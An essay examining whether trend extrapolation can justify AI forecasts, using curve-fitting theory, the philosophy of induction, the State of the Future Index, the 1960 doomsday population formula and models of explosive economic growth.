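# Can long-run trend data justify forecasts of AI progress?

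## What a trend forecast is and what it assumes

A trend forecast fits a curve to past measurements of some quantity and extends the curve to estimate future values. Demographers forecast populations this way, and engineers forecast the price of solar panels. In recent years, much of the argument over artificial intelligence has relied on similar charts of the computing power used to train a model, its scores on standard tests, or the length of the tasks it can finish.

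The quantity on such a chart is an indicator, which is anything that somebody measures repeatedly in the same way, such as a death rate, a cost or a test score. Trend extrapolation means continuing the indicator's fitted curve past the last measurement. Some forecasters instead use a composite index, which is a weighted average of several indicators scaled to a common range. The choice of weights can change the direction of the trend, even when the measurements stay the same. Suppose a country's school results rise from 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its air quality falls from 0.9 to 0.8. With equal weights, the index rises from 0.65 to 0.70. If air quality has three quarters of the weight, the index falls from 0.775 to 0.75.

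### Curve shapes and logarithmic scales

A hypothetical indicator, measured to the nearest whole number, stands at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15 in five successive years, starting with year 0. Each of the four curves below gives those five values when rounded.

| Curve | Formula (t = year) | Years 0 to 4 | Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 + 1.15t | 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 19 | 24 | 33 |
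| Exponential | 10 × 1.1^t | 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 21 | 31 | 67 |
| S-shaped | 25 / (1 + 1.5e^(−0.186t)) | 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Hyperbolic | 125 / (12.5 − t) | 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 28 | 250 | none |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, here 10%. An S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, starts out close to an exponential and slows as it nears a ceiling, here 25. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger, so the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. In this example, that date is midway between years 12 and 13, and the formula has no meaningful value after it.

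More data would help only somewhat. A measurement of 21 in year 8 would rule out every curve in the table except the exponential. But an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 instead of 25 also gives 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 and then 21, and it diverges from the exponential only later, with 49 in year 20 against 67. While a quantity is far below its ceiling, measurements of it give almost no information about where the ceiling is.

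Charts of growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 takes up as much room as the step from 20 to 40. If a quantity starts at a and grows by a fraction g each year, its value after t years is a(1 + g)^t. The logarithm of that value is log a + t log(1 + g), which plots as a straight line with slope log(1 + g). A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore means constant percentage growth, and so a constant doubling time of log 2 / log(1 + g), which for 10% a year is about 7.3 years. Linear growth flattens on such a chart, because a gain of 1.15 a year is 11.5% of 10 but only 3.5% of 33. The hyperbola steepens, because it takes six and a quarter years to get from 10 to 20 and half as long to get from 20 to 40.

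Scores on a test with a maximum mark must eventually level off, whatever happens to the ability being tested. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, gives scores for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and several leading models scored over 86% by 2024. A straight line through those two scores passes 100% during 2025.

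### Why a good fit does not justify a forecast

David Hume set out the general difficulty in 1739. As Henderson reconstructs the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the future will resemble the past. Pure reasoning cannot establish this assumption, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to the future already relies on it.

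Hume expected people to keep extrapolating. A more practical problem is that some regularities justify extrapolation and others do not. In Henderson's example, a person has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but that record is no reason to expect the same on the next one. Nelson Goodman sharpened the point in 1955 with an invented word, "grue", for things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the same observations fit a prediction that emeralds examined later will be green and a prediction that they will be blue. Similarly, the data up to year 8 fit both the exponential and the S-curve with a ceiling of 100.

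A common reply is to pick the simplest curve. The philosopher of science John Norton rejects this in *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, a chapter of his book on induction, because what looks simple depends on the choice of variables. An exponential has infinitely many terms when written as a sum of powers of t, but it becomes a straight line after taking logarithms.

Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that an inference is licensed by facts about its subject matter, not by its logical form. He compares the inference that all bismuth melts at 271°C because some samples do with the inference that all wax melts at 91°C because some samples do. The two have the same form, but chemists rely on the first and nobody should rely on the second. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.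 He treats curve fitting the same way. People use exponentials to describe growth because exponentials appear in the laws that govern growth. Growth is exponential if each year's increase is proportional to the amount already there; otherwise, an exponential that closely fits the data does so only by coincidence over that period.

Astronomers have long worked by this rule. When a planet strayed slightly from its expected ellipse, they could fit an adjusted ellipse to its path, but they treated the fit as tentative until they knew what was pulling on the planet. The search for what was pulling on Uranus led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Urbain Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's path, but nobody ever found it.

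One objection to this account is that the facts that license an inference rest on earlier inferences, which need facts of their own, and so on. Norton thinks the chain may end harmlessly in plain facts of experience. Henderson reports that Elliott Sober thinks Hume's sceptical conclusion survives in a new form. Others doubt that Norton can do without general rules of inference altogether. A forecaster can still use Norton's view without settling this dispute. Norton's view places the risk in a factual claim about what drives the growth rather than in the method, and people can investigate that claim.

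### The case for trend methods

Forecasters extrapolate AI trends even though nobody can fully explain what drives the growth. Sarma and colleagues make a reasonable case for doing so in their April 2026 review of the main ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people). Trend methods start from observable data, and similar extrapolations did reasonably well in adjacent fields. The review's example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In AI itself, "scaling laws", which relate a model's error to the computing power and data used to train it, have stayed surprisingly regular over several orders of magnitude. Forecasters can also check separate trends against one another. They can be more confident if computing power, test scores and task lengths all point the same way, and should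 treat it as a warning if these diverge.

Alternatives to trend forecasts, such as expert surveys, are not obviously better. In two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median estimate of when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for the full automation of labour was 2116. A fitted curve at least has assumptions that a critic can find and change.

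Still, one famous success is weak evidence for a whole method, especially when it became famous because the trend lasted so long. The cross-checks are also weaker than the number of trends suggests when the indicators share a cause, as when more computing power raises both test scores and task lengths. Sarma and colleagues themselves list the assumption of continuity as a limitation of the method, since an extrapolated curve includes no breakthroughs or plateaus. They add that almost no forecasts of general AI have been resolved, so there is little to calibrate forecasters against.

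### Four questions to put to a trend forecast

Whether a particular forecast is justified depends mainly on four questions: whether the indicator measures what people care about, whether anyone has tested the method out of sample, whether the growth has a known cause that will last, and whether the stated uncertainty widens as the forecast looks further ahead. The following sections raise each question where it affects the verdict on a case, rather than applying all four as a checklist.

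An indicator can stop tracking what it was meant to measure. This can happen when people aim at the measure itself, a problem known as Goodhart's law. AI developers compete on public tests, and test questions end up in training data, so scores can rise faster than the underlying ability. Even a sound indicator may not predict the outcome that matters. Factories in the United States adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, so a correct forecast of adoption would have been a poor guide to output. AI may spread faster, since software needs no new factory buildings, but an indicator of what a model can do still doesn't measure its effect on the economy.

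How closely a curve fits past data is a bad guide to how accurately it forecasts. The curve 10 + t + t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)/24 passes exactly through all five points of the invented series, which none of the curves in the table does before rounding, and it forecasts 88 for year 8. The 32-principle checklist in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) includes a rule against choosing a time-series model by its fit to the data used to build it. The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* describes as splitting the data, fitting the curve to one part and scoring it on the other. The checklist also calls for testing a method in the situations where people will use it and against reasonable alternatives. By that standard, the fact that a curve forecast well two years ahead is little reason to trust its forecasts twenty years ahead.

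Judging how long a trend will last requires knowing what drives it. It is a common mistake to assume that growth will simply continue, and another to conclude that it will soon slow because no exponential lasts for ever. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates repeatedly showed the decline levelling off, while the actual rates kept falling. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can say roughly when cases will peak. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. Extrapolating the record would have required forecasting budgets as well as engineering. Forecasters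 have only some of the knowledge they need for AI. They know what data centres cost, but they are unsure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and nobody can fully explain why the scaling laws hold.

For a process we know nothing about, Alexander falls back on "Lindy's law", which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In one version, a trend of age A has a chance of A/(A + s) of surviving another s years. If the present AI trend began in 2019 and was seven years old in 2026, its chance of ending within two years was 2/9, or 22%. The answer depends on the starting date, which Alexander concedes is somewhat arbitrary. If the trend began in 2010, where Sarma and colleagues begin their figures for growth in training compute, the chance falls to 11%.

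Uncertainty should grow the further ahead a forecast extends, even if the forecaster has the right shape of curve. If the invented indicator does grow exponentially, but at somewhere between 9% and 11% a year, its value will be between 15 and 17 in year 5, between 56 and 81 in year 20, and between roughly 740 and 1,850 in year 50. Lasting shocks to the growth itself and doubt about the curve's shape widen the range further. Norton's chapter uses engineering charts to explain why shape matters. Almost any curve that fits the measured points well can be used to estimate values between them, but curves that fit equally well can diverge quickly beyond them.

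Forecasters tend to make their ranges too narrow. On 14 January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best model would complete half the time at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. In February the evaluation group METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks long enough to measure it. Rescaled to the 60% coverage of Cotra's range, METR's interval spans about a factor of three, which is slightly wider than her range, although METR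 was measuring an existing model and she was forecasting eleven and a half months ahead.

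## The State of the Future Index: many indicators of human progress in one number

The State of the Future Index is a composite index of human progress, usually forecast ten years ahead. Theodore Gordon developed it in 2000 for the Millennium Project, an international think tank that asks panels of experts to choose the variables and their weights. According to the Millennium Project's *State of the Future Index*, the current version combines 29 variables and has a forecast to 2035. The variables include income per person, infant mortality, forest area, the number of armed conflicts and women's share of seats in parliament. The method is nearly all curve fitting and arithmetic, so it is easy to see how much each choice affects the result.

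### From 29 curves to one number

*Producing state of the future indexes using the international futures model* (Gordon, Hughes and colleagues, 2010) describes how to build an index. An analyst first collects past values of each variable, covering at least 20 years for a ten-year forecast. The data usually have gaps. In a trial with 30 countries and 24 variables, the project found only 57% of the data points it needed. It estimated the rest, for example by interpolating between known values or copying the pattern of a similar country.

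The analyst then fits a curve to each series and extends it. Gordon and colleagues describe using mostly straight lines and parabolas, while recent editions use whichever curve fits best in a curve-fitting program. The checklist in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* warns against selecting curves by best fit.

Because the variables have different units, the next step puts them on a common scale:

score = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

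A variable scores 0 at its "worst" value and 1 at its "best", even when the best value is the lower one, as with infant mortality. To get the index, the analyst multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for a reference year. The index is therefore always 1 in the reference year.

Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with two variables for an imaginary country. Life expectancy is 77 years in 2005 and a projected 80 in 2020, with a best value of 83, a worst value of 75 and a weight of 0.80. Income per person rises from 8,500 to 9,000, with a best value of 10,000, a worst value of 7,000 and a weight of 0.90.

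- Total for 2005: 0.80 × 2/8 + 0.90 × 1,500/3,000 = 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65
- Total for 2020: 0.80 × 5/8 + 0.90 × 2,000/3,000 = 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10
- Index for 2020: 1.10 / 0.65 = 1.69

People in this country live 4% longer and earn 6% more, but the index rises by 69%. The table shows how the index changes under other choices, with the same life expectancies and incomes.

| Choice | Total, 2005 | Total, 2020 | Index, 2020 |
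|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| Weight of life expectancy 0.40, not 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| Worst life expectancy 70, not 75 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Worldwide limits for both variables | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.06 |

The weights matter less here than the limits. Life expectancy alone would give an index of 2.50 and income alone 1.33, so no set of positive weights can take the result outside that range. The last row uses the limits from International Futures, a University of Denver computer model of 183 countries to which Gordon and colleagues added the index. These limits are the lowest and highest values for any country over the period, 27.9 and 83.88 years for life expectancy and about $520 and $75,980 for income. With these limits, the index gains 6% instead of 69%.

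In its own version of the index, the Millennium Project takes each limit of a variable's scale from its experts or from the data, whichever is more extreme, and Gordon and colleagues count extrapolated values as data. An extrapolation that is better than the experts' best value therefore becomes the top of the scale. For some variables in the 2035 index, the extrapolation is better than the panel's average "best". If the project still uses this older rule, such a variable can get the top score for reaching a level that the experts on average thought too good to be plausible.

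### Why the forecasts show growth slowing

Gordon and colleagues note that every global index up to then had the same general shape, with appreciable growth in the recent past and slower growth in the forecast. Glenn and Florescu (2017) reported the same pattern in *State of the Future 19.1*, with growth of 3.14% a year from 1990 to 2017 and a forecast of 1.14% a year for the following decade. They attributed the difference mostly to the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis and to worsening problems, and said the number of terrorist attacks had a large effect.

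Much of the slowdown arises because equal gains are a smaller percentage of a larger index. If the growth rates are compound, the index rose from 0.43 in 1990 to 1 in 2017 (taking 2017 as the reference year), an average gain of 0.021 a year. Ten more years of the same gains would take it to 1.21, which is growth of 1.9% a year. About three fifths of the fall from 3.14% to 1.14% would therefore occur even if the index kept rising by the same amount each year. The rest is a real slowdown, since the forecast has the index gaining 0.12 over the decade instead of 0.21.

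Some of that remaining slowdown may occur because literacy, access to safe water and internet use cannot exceed 100%. Internet use had risen from almost nothing to 52% of the world's population by 2017, so it had less room to grow than it had already grown. The starting level also affects growth. In the national forecasts, Brazil and Côte d'Ivoire both gain 0.038 in their totals between 2005 and 2020, but Côte d'Ivoire's index reaches 1.085 and Brazil's reaches 1.061 because Côte d'Ivoire starts lower.

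### COVID-19 as a test

It is fair to ask how well the index's fitted curves predicted later events. The Millennium Project writes that the index "is not a projection" and only helps to identify possible trajectories, and Glenn and Florescu call the curves mathematical extrapolations that nobody should treat as professional forecasts. On this reading, the index only describes what would happen if the curves continued, so later events can't prove it wrong. But Gordon and colleagues present it as one of the few indexes that come with forecasts, and the project uses it to discuss whether the world's prospects are improving.

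The project warns against comparing most editions because the variables change. The 2030 and 2035 indexes are an exception, since they share the same 29 variables, but only the 2035 index includes data from the COVID-19 pandemic. The project plotted both up to 2030 and described the pandemic's negative effect as very noticeable, but gave no figure for the gap. Income per person, population growth and life expectancy were among the variables that moved most, with dips in 2020 to 2022. The earlier curves had no such dip because nothing in the preceding 20 years of data would have produced one.

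This is only a partial out-of-sample test. Statistical agencies had revised some of the older data in the meantime, so the two lines differ even for years before the pandemic. The 2030 index was also only partly a pre-pandemic forecast. For its *2030 State of the Future Index* (2022), the Millennium Project invited experts to judge the best and worst plausible values in January and February 2022, when they already knew about COVID-19.

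After about 2022, the comparison is between two extrapolations, and the later one may be too pessimistic because a temporary shock at the end of the data changes a fitted curve as much as a lasting one would. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to 20 years of life expectancy, and a pandemic lowers the last three values by one year. The forecast for ten years after the data end falls by 0.9 years, even if life expectancy recovers completely the year after the data end. World life expectancy does seem to have recovered. It was 72 years in the 2017 edition and a little over 73 in the Millennium Project's *State of the Future 20.0*, published in 2024.

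### Trend Impact Analysis

In the late 1970s, Gordon had proposed Trend Impact Analysis, a way to add future events to a fitted curve. Many earlier editions of the index used it. The analyst fits a baseline curve, then asks experts which events could push the variable off it, how likely each event is in each year, and how large its effect would be. The events should be new, because the curve already reflects the effects of old ones. A computer then simulates the future thousands of times. Each run randomly determines which events happen and adds their effects to the baseline. The median result is the new forecast, and the spread of results gives a range.

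Taghizadeh, Alesaeidi and colleagues (2023) applied the method to overweight and obesity among Iranian children in *Trend Impact Analysis (TIA) of community-based futures study for pediatric obesity*. A straight line through six measurements from 2008 to 2018 gave a rate of 29.1% in 2031. Experts then judged seven possible events, such as taxes on unhealthy food and a continuing pandemic. With all seven included, the forecast fell to 23.1%, with a 95% range of 20.8% to 26.7%. Nine experts took part in the final round, and their opinions lowered the forecast by six percentage points, slightly more than the measured rise from 2008 to 2018.

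The range is too narrow because it covers uncertainty about the events but not error in the line, which is based on six points. The simulation may also contain a mistake. Taghizadeh and colleagues write that an event takes effect when a random number between 0 and 1 is higher than the event's probability, which would make an event with a 90% chance happen in only 10% of the draws. If the computation followed this description, the adjusted forecasts are wrong.

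The method can only include events that a panelist thinks of, and a rare event hardly changes the central forecast even when it is included. A pandemic with a 2% chance each year would occur in about 18% of the runs over ten years, so a reader would see the risk only at the edge of the range.

### Gains that offset losses

COVID-19 lowered both life expectancy and population growth. Gordon and colleagues count slower population growth as better in their table of limits, so a pandemic that kills many people lowers the life expectancy score but raises the population growth score. They note that some countries with falling birth rates would disagree with that choice.

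In any weighted sum, gains in one variable offset losses in another at a fixed rate. In the example with two variables, losing a year of life expectancy lowers the index by 0.80 × 1/8 = 0.10, and an extra 333 in annual income per person restores it. With the full set of weights and limits in the International Futures model, a year of life expectancy is worth about $1,280 of annual income per person. A country that loses forest on 10% of its land keeps the same score if another 7.5% of its population starts using the internet.

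Nigeria is a real example of this. It has the highest projected index of all the countries in the model. Between 2005 and 2030, the model projects that Nigeria's internet use will rise more than 300-fold from a tiny base, its income per person will roughly double, and the forested share of its land will fall by about a third. When Gordon and colleagues explain Nigeria's steep rise, the only loss they mention is higher debt payments. *The Unsustainable Development Index* reports a similar problem with the SDG Index, which averages countries' scores on the United Nations' 17 development goals. That index correlates negatively with three outside measures of environmental performance.

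The Millennium Project acknowledges that its index can hide losses in this way. It also observes that the world is improving in more areas than it is getting worse, but the areas of decline or stagnation are crucial for human survival. The formula has no good way to reflect how crucial those areas are. The 20 weights that Gordon and colleagues list range only from 5.97 for HIV infection to 8.63 for research spending, which has a higher weight than infant mortality. Even if research spending fell from its best value to its worst, the total would drop by less than 6% of its maximum.

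The weights come from experts' ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. In *State of the Future*, a critical review of one of the project's annual reports, Loveridge (2012) called it "a little ambitious" to give such judgments to two decimal places. The project warns readers not to mistake the graph's apparent precision for accuracy. A country's total can also hide obvious errors. In the formula in Gordon and colleagues' appendix, the scales for corruption and population growth are the reverse of those in their table, so the most corrupt government gets the highest score. This may be only a misprint.

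### The version for a world with general AI

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* for hopeful and plausible descriptions of the year 2045. Entries had to assume that artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years by then, and that there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. The Millennium Project computed a special index for the competition, the *World Building State of the Future Index*, which extends 12 variables 25 years ahead, to 2050, from 30 years of data. The project called this an exception, since its usual ratio of data to forecast would require 50 years of data.

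The 12 variables are income per person, inequality, unemployment, poverty, life expectancy, undernourishment, safe drinking water, greenhouse gases, literacy, armed conflicts, internet use and research spending. None of them measures what AI systems can do, how often they cause harm or whether people can control them. AI could affect the index only after it had changed one of these variables, such as unemployment. The data also come from decades without general AI, so the curves extend trends from a world different from the one the contestants had to describe.

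Contestants dealt with safety in prose. In *Timeline to 2045*, one contestant reproduced the first question, which was how the contestant's world had kept general AI safe and controlled so far (dw2, 2022). The rules had already excluded the worst answers. There is little public record of whether or how contestants used the index.

In 2017, Glenn and Florescu suggested that someone could build a State of the Future Index for AI itself, but the main index still has no AI variable. In its 2024 report, the Millennium Project states that the human condition will be better in 2035 than today if the trends in the index's 29 variables continue. It also warns that general AI could arrive within the decade, and that thousands of unregulated systems could give rise to a superintelligence that threatens humanity's existence.

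## Two thousand years of growth: the 1960 population formula and its successors

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had fitted a curve to estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and the curve went to infinity at about that date. The date has passed, and the world's population is a little over 8 billion. Economists later fitted similar curves to world output, and some researchers use the results to argue that artificial intelligence could make the economy grow ten times faster.

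### Deriving the formula

Many models of animal populations assume growth slows as numbers rise, because more animals compete for the same food. The resulting S-curve fits the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people were different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could develop better technology and grow faster still.

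In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population N. If the growth rate is N/K, where K is a constant, the number of people added per year is

dN/dt = N × N/K = N²/K

It follows that 1/N falls by a fixed amount, 1/K, every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. If T is the number of years left until that date, then N = K/T, which is the hyperbola.

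The three authors also let the data determine how strongly population affects growth. They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), which leads to

N = K/T^k

They fitted this formula to 24 population estimates and obtained K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.99 and a final date of 2026.87 (13 November 2026), plus or minus 5.5 years. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. Yakovenko (2025) says in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

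With k so close to 1, the growth rate is about 1/T, and the population doubles in about half the time left. The formula gives growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, when T was 67 years, 4% in 2002 and 14% in 2020. Few countries have ever grown by 4% a year through births alone, so the formula was bound to fail early in this century whatever people decided about having children. Forecasters who fit faster-than-exponential curves to AI data, as some do with METR's task lengths, can run into the same problem, because such curves can reach infinity at a finite date.

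### What the authors claimed

According to the article's subtitle, population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* listed further conditions, including no nuclear war and an unlimited food supply. The authors argued for population control. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so famine would not stop the growth, and they wanted society to limit families to slightly more than two children. On this reading, the fall in birth rates that made the formula fail was roughly what they had recommended.

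They also claimed that, using the same equation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They said they could predict it to within about ten years themselves, because they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their data. These claims about forecasting accuracy do not fit easily with a purely conditional projection. They titled their 1962 reply to critics "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The Millennium Project makes a similar distinction about its index.

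Modern population estimates do not support the claim about Elizabeth I. Yakovenko refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that this hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Earlier data follow a slower curve, which reaches infinity in 3130. If Elizabeth's advisers had fitted that curve, their date would have been about 1,100 years later than 2026.

The length of the record was therefore misleading. Under Lindy's law, a trend that has lasted 1,960 years has only a 2% chance of ending within the next 40. If the trend began in 1700, the chance is 13%. The 1960 extrapolation would also have easily met the Millennium Project's usual ratio of two years of data for each year of forecast.

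### Thirty years of success, then failure

The table compares the formula with later counts, in billions of people. The round figures for 1960, 1974, 1987 and 2011 come from Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), and the others from the United Nations.

| Year | Years left | Formula | Count | Count compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +7% |
| 1974 | 52.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 | +14% |
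| 1987 | 39.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | +7% |
| 1990 | 36.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | +5% |
| 2000 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 6.1 | −11% |
| 2011 | 15.9 | 11.6 | 7.0 | −40% |
| 2020 | 6.9 | 27 | 7.8 | −71% |

For more than thirty years, the formula's only errors were underestimates. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two progress reports in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. By 2000 it was well behind. The forecast's margin of error is too small to explain the shortfall. Moving the date 5.5 years later, with the other constants unchanged, still gives about 15 billion people for 2020.

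These checks were out-of-sample tests, but they compared population totals when they should have compared growth rates. The formula's central prediction was that growth would speed up, and growth had stopped speeding up long before the total fell behind. Between 1960 and 1974, the counts in the table grew by 2.1% a year, compared with 1.7% for the formula. Between 1974 and 1987, they grew by 1.7% a year, while the formula's rate rose to 2.2%. When Umpleby reported that the population was ahead of schedule, it had been growing more slowly than the formula predicted for about a decade, and the total was still ahead only because of its earlier lead.

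The choice of quantity also explains why recent authors disagree about when the pattern ended. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, analysed growth rates and found that the formula fits for about 290 years, after which the trend reversed and has stayed reversed for six decades. Yakovenko plotted 1/N, which should fall in a straight line if the formula holds, and saw it depart from that line only after 2000.

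In the theory behind the formula, more people produce more technology, and better technology supports more people. Davidson (2021) explains in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that the second relationship stopped holding in the richer countries in about 1880, when people began to have fewer children even as they became wealthier. This shift was part of the demographic transition, which usually begins with falling death rates, which speed up population growth, and ends with falling birth rates, which slow it down. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

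Evidence against the formula's causal assumption therefore existed eighty years before its publication, but only in data on births and incomes, not in the world population total. Demographers who project births and deaths separately did better. The United Nations' 1975 medium projection for 2000 was 6.25 billion, 2% or 3% too high, while the formula's was 13% too high. The comparison gives the United Nations a slight advantage, because it had 15 more years of data.

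Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, after which population falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. The new curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023, but the 1960 formula also fitted well when it was published. For the population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, growth would have to slow to an average of 24 million people a year from 2023, compared with nearly 90 million a year between 2011 and 2023.

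### From population to economic output

When higher incomes no longer led people to have larger families, population growth slowed, but people still became richer and world output kept growing. This led some researchers to ask whether output follows its own accelerating curve.

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described economic history as a sequence of growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode, output grows exponentially, with a doubling time much shorter than in the mode before. Output never becomes infinite in this model, but another change of mode could make growth far faster than it is today. There have been only two such changes, which is little evidence of when a third would come or how large it would be.

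*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) returned to a single accelerating curve. Roodman, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks can push output up or down, and each shock affects everything that follows. He fitted the model to the data and simulated 10,000 possible futures from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still gives 2047 as the median.

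Roodman interprets the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse. He does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash. The 16-year range does not account for uncertainty about whether the model has the right form, so it is much too narrow for the real economy.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and predicting the next observation. If the model were right, the actual values would be spread evenly across the percentiles of its predictions. Instead, the values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all low. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower than it predicted.

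A simpler version of Roodman's curve, without random shocks, shows the size of the recent shortfall. It gives output of $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046. A curve that passes through those values and becomes infinite in 2047 grows by more than 6% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year. The curve's level in 2019 is close to the real one, but its growth rate is much too high, the same fault the population formula had in the 1980s.

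### Why growth might speed up again

Roodman's curve has more theory behind it than a good fit. In standard growth models, an economy produces output from labour, capital (such as machines and buildings), skills and technology. He gives an example that starts with one unit of each and one unit of output:

1. In the first generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4.
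2. With four times the output, people can invest four times as much. Each input rises from 2 to 6, or threefold, and output rises ninefold, to 36.
3. Continuing the same way, each input rises from 6 to 42, or sevenfold, and output rises 49-fold, to 1,764.

Growth speeds up because output feeds back into every input. The economist Robert Solow avoided this acceleration in his influential model by assuming that labour and technology grow at rates that do not depend on output. The assumption about labour suits modern rich countries, where more income no longer means more workers.

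Davidson argues that AI could restore a feedback loop that ended in about 1880. Until then, new ideas supported more people, who had more ideas. If AI systems could do research as well as people, new ideas would lead to better chips, better software and more wealth. These would make it possible to run more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson calls growth "explosive" if world output rises by 30% a year, doubling every two to three years.

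He also gives an argument that does not depend on ancient history. A billion new laptops would make people more productive, but after ten billion or so, another billion would add little because there would not be enough people to use them. If companies could also build AI workers to use the laptops, the shortage of people would no longer limit growth. Many standard models predict explosive growth under this assumption.

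Davidson estimated at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century. He combined a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough with a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. He also gave at least a 25% chance to much slower growth, with output taking about 50 years to double by 2100. These forecasts are far less confident than Roodman's curve would suggest.

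*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* cites a survey of economists who were more sceptical still. Each thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them growth data only for the 20th century and did not ask about AI.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues suggest, more reassuringly, that AI growth may avoid a singularity as population growth did. The comparison is weak because population growth slowed when people chose to have fewer children, and companies have no similar reason to build fewer AI systems as they get richer. Limits on energy, materials or useful research problems could slow AI, but the population data don't show when.

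### How much ancient history can show

The most serious objection is that early figures for world output are derived from population estimates, not measured. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so output before then was mostly proportional to population. The output curve therefore provides little independent support for the population curve over most of its length.

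Davidson accepts that the early figures are very uncertain, and that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. In that case, the data would show a single large acceleration around the Industrial Revolution instead of a steady one over millennia. In 2002, Hansen and Prescott proposed a model of such a change. Limited land causes diminishing returns in farming until technology improves enough for firms to switch to methods that need less land. Growth then rises once and stays at its new level.

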